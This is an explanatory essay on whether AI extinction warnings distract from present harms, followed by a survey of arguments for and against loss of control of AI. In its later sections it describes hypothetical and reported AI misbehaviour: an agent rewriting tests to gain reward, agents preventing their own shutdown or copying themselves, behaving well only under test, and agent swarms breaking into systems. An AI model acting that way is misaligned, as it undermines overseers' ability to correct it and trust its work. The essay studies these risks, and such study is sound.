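In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking all the participants for their p(doom). *The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, begins with this scene. They call such language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" and contrast it with harms that have already happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a video of a thief. In February 2023 another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. Both are Black, as are most people known to have been wrongly matched. The book also describes apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a system called The Gospel, which helped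 the Israeli military choose many more targets in Gaza.

Hanna and Bender had made the same argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and the often traumatic work of labelling data to keep a model's worst output from users. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave President Biden in 2023 "toothless". *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes their book's complaint that people who say they care about humanity's future should be building support for cutting carbon emissions, but the industry is racing to build models that use more energy.

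Bender argues in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that describing AI as acting by itself leaves out the humans who built and used it, and so hides who is accountable. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research, says much the same about data workers. TIME quotes her view that the image of a sentient machine with no humans involved is part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru and Bender wrote with two colleagues in 2023, says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations".

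They were responding to the open letter that cited their research and asked for a pause in AI development. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Their point about blame is fair when someone warns that "AI" might kill everybody without mentioning any company, but it is less fair to Coxon, who named the two companies he was accusing.

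When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May, Dylan Baker of DAIR told Popular Science that such talk distracted both the public and regulators (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

The argument returned within days of Coxon's resignation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Ball (2026) makes a similar argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) makes a different and perhaps stronger point, that overstating what AI can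 do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, which would be harmful even if the warnings distracted nobody.

Whether extinction stories take attention from other harms is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for the public, lawmakers and research funders. The best evidence is about the public.

### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

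Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. This mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study Hoes and Gilardi asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

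The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
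| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would look true by chance. Only the first result in the table is clearly distinguishable from chance. It is evidence against the distraction argument, since people who read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

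The one sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, and its P-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third study. The unadjusted P-value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 and makes a drop of that size unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas in the second study each person rated one from each category. A small effect on British readers remains possible.

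In the third study, people also rated immediate harms well above existential risks for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about the same for impact. They did so regardless of which headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Her caution is sensible because the questionnaire's direct questions about present harms reminded everyone of what extinction stories are supposed to make them forget. A newspaper reader who gets a story about extinction instead of one about a wrongful arrest has no such reminder.

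Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, while the critics' argument is about which concerns take priority. The first two studies did include rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to judge the distraction hypothesis.

### What people say would make them act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and wanted to know how to get the public to demand AI regulation. In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

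Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time. A message that people chose as most likely and least likely equally often scored about zero.

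Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, which is slightly too strong, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method gives only relative scores, so even the lowest theme may move some people. Only three messages covered extinction, a small sample of what could be said about it. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and an unlucky choice of words could have done the same to existential risk. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation.

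This result counts against the claim that extinction stories captivate the public. If people respond more to jobs and children, extinction is a poor way to distract them. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, apart from a small peak around the 2023 statement. Searches about AI and suicide and searches for AI regulation both jumped in August 2025, when the news covered the death of a 16-year-old. Search data are a crude measure, but they suggest that a present harm can get plenty of attention when there is a particular victim. Quinnipiac also found that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI.

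The test implies that people who campaign about extinction have been using their least effective message. Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead. Public anger about chatbots that harm children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability, which might later help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that the anger might produce only age limits. The critics would get the emphasis on present harms they have asked for, though some may dislike seeing those harms used to win support for another cause.

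### Lawmakers

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the Zurich one on legislators. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

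Politicians' actions only partly support the critics. Schumer asked about p(doom) at the eighth of nine forums, and others dealt with subjects such as work, elections and privacy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the statement on extinction, and covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm.

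The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because it concentrated on existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends that choice by comparing it with climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to others. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it would not justify a government that never addressed the present harms of AI.

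Events since then have supported the critics a little. Legislators spent time on the state laws on the most advanced models and the similar bills in Congress, and they might have spent some of it on facial recognition or hiring software instead. But the audits and incident reports that the state laws provide for could expose ordinary harms too, and legislators might otherwise have spent the time on something unrelated to AI. A researcher could compare how many bills on present harms states passed before and after they took up catastrophic risks, using states that never took up those risks as a control group.

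In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who work at AlgorithmWatch like Kayser-Bril, describe a more personal kind of influence. They point out that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, funded a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. Heinrich later helped Schumer lead the Senate forums. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to an important office, but not that the senator neglected anything as a result.

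### Research money

Müller and Spielkamp also cite a 2023 overview, according to which Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research. Organisations that study present harms get much less from any one donor. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it awarded another $1.1 million over two years. It also awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in 2023.

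The gap is large, but Ford's yearly support for both groups rose in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Grants take months to arrange, so these figures show only that funding did not suddenly collapse.

Whether safety research took money from this work depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy would probably have put more of the money into pandemic prevention and malaria nets than into audits of police software. The critics have a better case when the money is public. Müller and Spielkamp mention the Alignment Project, which the British government launched in 2025 with partners including other governments, companies and charities. A research ministry that pays for work on controlling future systems may well have less to spend on present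 ones. Researchers' time is also limited, so a computer scientist who works on alignment has less time to study bias.

### ChatGPT and the question of cause

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, drawing on an editorial in *Nature* and on critics such as Gebru:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
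2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect in the first premise, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, impressed investors and frightened other people at the same time. Investment and fear would then have risen together even if neither affected the other.

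They explain the prominence of executives in a similar way. Rich and powerful companies usually dominate debates about their own industries, as tobacco and energy companies did. They answer the charge that companies steer the discussion towards the future with an example from 2024, when Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also doubt that a company would use warnings of extinction as a distraction, because frightened voters might demand more regulation now.

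The point about ChatGPT is a good reply to anyone who infers cause from timing, as the *Nature* editorial and Kayser-Bril do to some extent, but it doesn't show that the warnings had no effect of their own. ChatGPT could have started both the investment and the worry, and the worry could then have added to the investment. The evidence about companies is also somewhat dated, as Amodei's essays show.

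Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction also attributes to the critics claims they don't need. Bender and Hanna could give up the claim about investment and still argue that a senator who spends an afternoon on p(doom) isn't spending it on wrongful arrests. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, since concern about one danger of a technology can draw attention to others. But they concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. For example, a government worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning the data that models learn from, which could do nothing to stop a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he had no obvious interest in making this concession.

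### When one risk outweighs all the others

Müller and Spielkamp give the critics' best answer. They accept that work on present and future harms could be complementary, but argue that it stops being so when people rank the harms by the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves 10 million lives in expectation:

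10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000

By this calculation, the project is worth ten times as much as a programme that is certain to save a million people alive today. Wrongful arrests in Detroit would hardly count. Someone who reasons this way might agree that present harms matter and still never judge them worth limited money or time. The Zurich experiments can't answer this objection, because they tested how ordinary readers respond to headlines and the objection is about how funders and officials set priorities.

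Müller and Spielkamp add that this way of thinking suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter, so worrying about extinction doesn't hurt their business in either case. This argument leaves out the outcomes between these two. A system that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would threaten its developer's profits, and so would a law that limited how fast the company could improve its models.

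The warnings of September 2026 also don't depend on counting future people. About eight billion people are alive now, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% means over 800 million expected deaths, and anyone who believed it could put extinction first without being a longtermist. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be eight, and people already jailed because of software would have a much stronger claim on senators' time. Bender and Hanna think p(doom) estimates rest on fantasy, so they see almost any time spent on extinction as wasted. The distraction argument therefore depends heavily on how likely loss of control is, which data about attention and funding can't establish.

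## Why researchers take loss of control seriously

### Warnings from before the industry

The fear of losing control of thinking machines is decades older than the companies that critics accuse of using it as marketing. On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing believed that a suitably programmed computer could think, and that it might then think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected humanity to feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

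Turing also answered the common reply that a computer can only do what people order it to. He agreed, but said that people can give an order without knowing what will come of it, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. In another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler had already raised it in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, in which he called for the destruction of every machine, as Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* recounts.

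The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, came much closer to the present argument. Programs that learned from experience could already beat their own programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines too. They would have to train them on war games, because gathering experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while the country was destroyed.

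Wiener's other example was a bottle factory whose program maximises output and could bankrupt the owner with unsold bottles. Because machines act faster than people, the owner might not realise in time that he should switch the machine off. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they can't easily stop, they must make sure its purpose is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

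The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition.

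Good's paper, however, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon, which is closer to a sales pitch than anything in Wiener. He had also raised the idea in 1959 at IBM, which sold computers but had no ultraintelligent machine to sell. In a research lecture there, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race".

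Good was also a poor forecaster, guessing in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that all this would happen in 1978. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the benefits. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. In 2026 Coxon said much the same about competition between companies.

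These dates show that AI companies didn't invent the fear. The companies could still be exploiting it now, and a worry's age doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Chess robots and tax returns

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation of why a machine with a harmless purpose would resist people who tried to stop it, which Turing, Wiener and Good had not done. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asks his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so an intelligent robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and get more resources, since both would help it win more games. Omohundro compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

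He thought such a system would also protect its goal. An agent that loved books would have reason to resist being altered to want to burn them, because it would then work against everything it had valued. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

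In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or decency. His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

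Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the system feels and struggles to resist. He compared the tendencies to filing a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do that, but people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

Bostrom's claims are weaker than popular versions of them. His orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he says it doesn't cover how easy any of them would be to build. He also notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Both gave designers a reason to expect trouble if they do nothing to prevent it, but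 neither proved that advanced AI will rebel.

### The argument, step by step

Modern AI systems are not chess robots with a goal that somebody wrote down. Developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well. The present argument for taking loss of control seriously therefore starts with training:

1. Developers train AI systems to do well on measures of performance.
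2. Those measures differ from what the developers intend.
3. A capable system may in effect pursue the measure, or something that went along with it in training, instead of what the developers intended.
4. For many goals, it is useful to stay switched on and to gain resources.
5. AI systems are becoming more capable, and people let them do more without supervision.
6. When a system pursues the wrong thing, attempts to correct it may fail.
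7. So people could lose control of a capable system that nobody meant to be dangerous.

Suppose a developer trains a programming agent to repair bugs and gives it one point whenever the software passes its tests. An honest repair passes 60% of the time. The agent can also rewrite the tests so that anything passes, but a reviewer catches this 20% of the time and withholds the point. Cheating then earns 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so training makes cheating more common. For honest work to earn more, the reviewer would have to catch more than 40% of the rewritten tests. If the agent improves until its honest repairs pass 95% of the time, catching more than 5% is enough, but developers tend to move on to harder tasks, which are also harder to check.

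This covers the first two steps and does not require the agent to understand anything about the reviewer. The third step is less certain. A system that scores well may have learned to do what its developers intended, to get a high score by any means, or to do something else that happened to score well in training. Its behaviour in training may look the same in all three cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues describe a video-game agent trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

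That agent was harmless because it could only run. The fifth step is about systems that can do more, and the trend is clearly toward systems that act without a person checking each action first. A person who reads a chatbot's suggestions before acting on them can reject the bad ones. But the model that attacked the HAWK signature scheme worked for 60 hours, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted as a swarm, so nobody could have checked each action before it happened.

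Correction could fail in several ways. Wiener thought people would be too slow. A capable system might behave well whenever it appeared to be under test, or leave copies of itself elsewhere. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a more gradual loss of control that would not require any single system to escape. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to systems that improved whatever people could measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profits, until the figures no longer meant much and nobody could run things without the machines.

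The safety researcher Rohin Shah takes a more hopeful view of the sixth step, in a conversation discussed in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He thinks AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the small failures, as they did when they noticed that AI systems were unfair and began to study fairness. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that waiting for problems to appear is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. Their comparison assumes that the first fire will be large, which Shah doubts. A better reply is that small failures help only if people find their cause and fix it, and competitive pressure may lead a company to patch the symptom and release the system anyway.

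Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also answer too quickly the objection that the argument needs many steps and fails if any one of them is false. They reply that AI is already harmful and will become more so, but harm from current systems doesn't establish that people will lose control of future ones. The objection is a good reason not to treat the conclusion as certain, but a sequence of fairly likely steps can still leave a risk worth guarding against.

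The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Swoboda and colleagues include one in their reconstruction of the usual case for existential risk to explain how an AI system could become so much cleverer than people that nobody could ever regain control. But the botnet that Amodei fears would not have to be superintelligent. An explosion would make such a loss of control much worse and leave people less time to respond.

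### An agent with an off switch

The fourth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and will certainly finish if it keeps running. There is a 10% chance that an operator switches it off first. If the agent does nothing about the switch, its expected score is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

If the AI prevents the shutdown, it scores 1 minus a penalty for the effort, compared with 0.9 if it doesn't. Preventing the shutdown therefore raises its score whenever the penalty is below 0.1. This result doesn't depend on the AI fearing death or disliking its operator, and it is the same whether the task is curing malaria or counting sand.

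An agent's incentive to prevent shutdown grows as tasks get longer. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1, and there is a 1% chance each hour that somebody shuts the agent down. Preventing shutdown is then worth 0.01 on a one-hour task. On a 60-hour task, the chance of shutdown is about 45%, so preventing it is worth about 0.45.

Developers could change this calculation by subtracting a point whenever they catch the agent tampering with the switch, but in the first example they would have to catch it more than 10% of the time for tampering to lower its expected score. Or they could give the agent a point when they switch it off, so that being switched off loses it nothing. But if they give it even slightly more than a point, it scores higher by getting itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving. Nate Soares and colleagues studied schemes of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none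 that met all their requirements. One difficulty is that an agent that scores the same whether or not anyone presses the switch has no reason to keep the switch working.

All of this assumes that the agent considers the switch when it chooses what to do. A system that never does so gets no benefit from the 0.1, and we can't tell from the calculation whether training produces systems that do.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a more promising way to change the result. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human reaches for the switch, that tells the robot the action was probably a bad one, so not taking it serves the robot's goal.

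Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting at once. If it leaves the decision to a human who is always right, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. A fallible human makes deference less attractive:

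| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Defers to a human who is always right | Defers to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, it defers to both the perfect human and the fallible one. At 95%, it defers only to the perfect human and bypasses the other. At 100%, it gains nothing by deferring to either. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

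According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too sure of itself has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too unsure defers so often that it is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Developers should therefore avoid methods that leave a system overconfident about people's wishes. Commercial pressure works against this, because customers pay for agents that get on with the job without asking.

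The game also assumes that the robot is trying to satisfy the human, which is the hardest part to achieve. If training has given the robot a different goal, it may be very uncertain about the human's wishes and still have no reason to satisfy them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace examples like the chess robot with mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), they ask which choices would be best for an agent whose goal is unknown. They define a position's power, roughly, as the average score an agent could achieve from there across many possible goals. A position with more options usually has more power.

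A small case shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, where it stays for ever. The right path leads to a room with three doors, each leading to a different place where it can also stay for ever. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to these four endings, and shutdown gets the highest score in six of them. In the other 18, the best ending is behind one of the doors, so an agent that cares mainly about where it ends up should go right. With 99 doors, it should go right in 99% of cases.

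Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for agents in environments with certain symmetries. For most goals, meaning most ways of rearranging the scores, the best policy keeps options open, and an agent that gives enough weight to the future avoids immediate shutdown.

But the theorems rest on strong assumptions. The agent always makes the best possible choice and can see its whole situation. Its scores depend on where it ends up, whereas a system trained to answer politely is scored on how it behaves. Most importantly, "most goals" counts every arrangement of the scores equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. They try to select the unusual ones under which the system accepts shutdown, and the theorems can't be used to predict how often they will succeed. "Power" here also means only having options, so the agent that goes right has not harmed anyone by doing so.

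In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They showed that a similar tendency to seek power appears in any decision procedure that can easily be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings. Such procedures are closer to trained networks, and Turner has since criticised the earlier paper for its focus on optimal agents. The later theorem is still about how many settings would lead to power-seeking, which doesn't establish how likely training is to produce it, because training doesn't pick settings at random.

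### Objections to the argument itself

Many people reject this argument for reasons unrelated to who profits from it.

Richard Seymour, who also makes the marketing charge, has a separate philosophical objection. He writes in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, it is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no continuous existence between uses. Researchers may say that it has a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, but the "goal" is only their description of a regularity in its output. He accuses Bostrom's followers of then treating the description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

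In a 1962 essay, Good considered the complaint that machines can't be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He observed that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". Such a missile is just as dangerous to a person in its path whether or not it has motives. An AI agent can also work on a task for days without a model that runs continuously. Developers run the model again and again, each time giving it a record of what it has done so far and access to tools.

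Seymour has a stronger case when he questions the step from a regularity to new goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it will never stop anyone from removing its batteries. A description that fits a model's behaviour in familiar circumstances may not fit in strange ones, where the model may do something useless rather than cunning. The argument works only if the system finds new means to the same end when circumstances change. Whether language models do this is an empirical question that the definition of a goal can't answer.

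In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador object that people who fear losing control of AI confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have that urge because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank. AI systems did not evolve, so LeCun and Zador argue that they will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

Bostrom would agree with most of this. He warns against expecting human passions in a machine, and the chess robot does not seek rank. In a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun on this point, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone has switched it off. LeCun answered that people clever enough to build such a machine would not give it a foolish objective and no safeguards.

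This is a better objection than the one about dominance because it addresses the second and sixth steps of the argument. LeCun wants engineers to build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails that are part of the design. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby, and LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. The two men disagree about the danger but seem to agree that somebody has to build the protection in. Today's language models don't have the kind of guardrails LeCun describes. Their developers train them to behave well, so their good behavior is subject to the same gap between what training measures and what developers intend as everything else they learn.

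Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the orthogonality thesis holds in practice. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. A system that had read most of what people have written would certainly understand those values. Bostrom replies that a system can understand a value without acting on it, as fraudsters do. But he has shown only that a clever system without our values is possible. Mitchell could still be right that systems trained on human writing usually pick up human values. If so, the remaining question is how reliably they would act on those values under pressure. Acting on them most of the time may not be enough for a system that runs in millions of copies.

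Andrew Ng used to say that worrying about losing control of AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that people are already spending heavily on ever more capable AI, so a fairer comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Ng's comparison made more sense when the best systems could barely write a paragraph. Anyone making it now would have to explain why a system that can do original research in cryptography is still far from being dangerous.

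In the most recent objection, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

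If they are right, the fifth step is slower than it looks, because a hospital or an army takes years to hand decisions to a new system. That leaves time to discover what is wrong with it. Taking over a country would also presumably involve persuasion, strategy and other work that nobody can mark as right or wrong. A system that excels only at checkable tasks, such as mathematics, might be hopeless at that work.

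Slow adoption protects people much less from a system that can spread without being adopted. A swarm that breaks into computers doesn't need anyone to buy it, and breaking in is a checkable task, since the attacker either gets access or doesn't. AI companies are also the organisations that adopt AI fastest, so the systems with the most freedom to act may be the ones closest to the controls. Resilience would still help, because an attack that spreads through old, unpatched software does less damage where people have updated it and can restore their systems from backups. Someone could accept the whole argument for loss of control and still think that resilience, which Kapoor and his colleagues recommend, is one of the best defences against it.

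### Researchers outside the companies

Some of the people most worried by the argument don't work for an AI company, though most of them have some connection to the industry. In November 2026 Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). His reasoning is close to the first three steps above. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he fears that they are learning to game the grading.

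Christiano helped to invent the grading as lead author of the 2017 paper that established how to train AI systems from human feedback. Dario Amodei was one of his co-authors. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021. He was later one of the first trustees of the body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, and left that role in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. He is therefore unusually well informed, but his ties to both companies mean he is not entirely an outsider.

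Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He joined Google when it bought his small company in 2013 and left ten years later to speak more freely. His research on neural networks underlies all the systems he now fears, so he has little obvious reason to exaggerate their dangers, though he might be inclined to overestimate their abilities.

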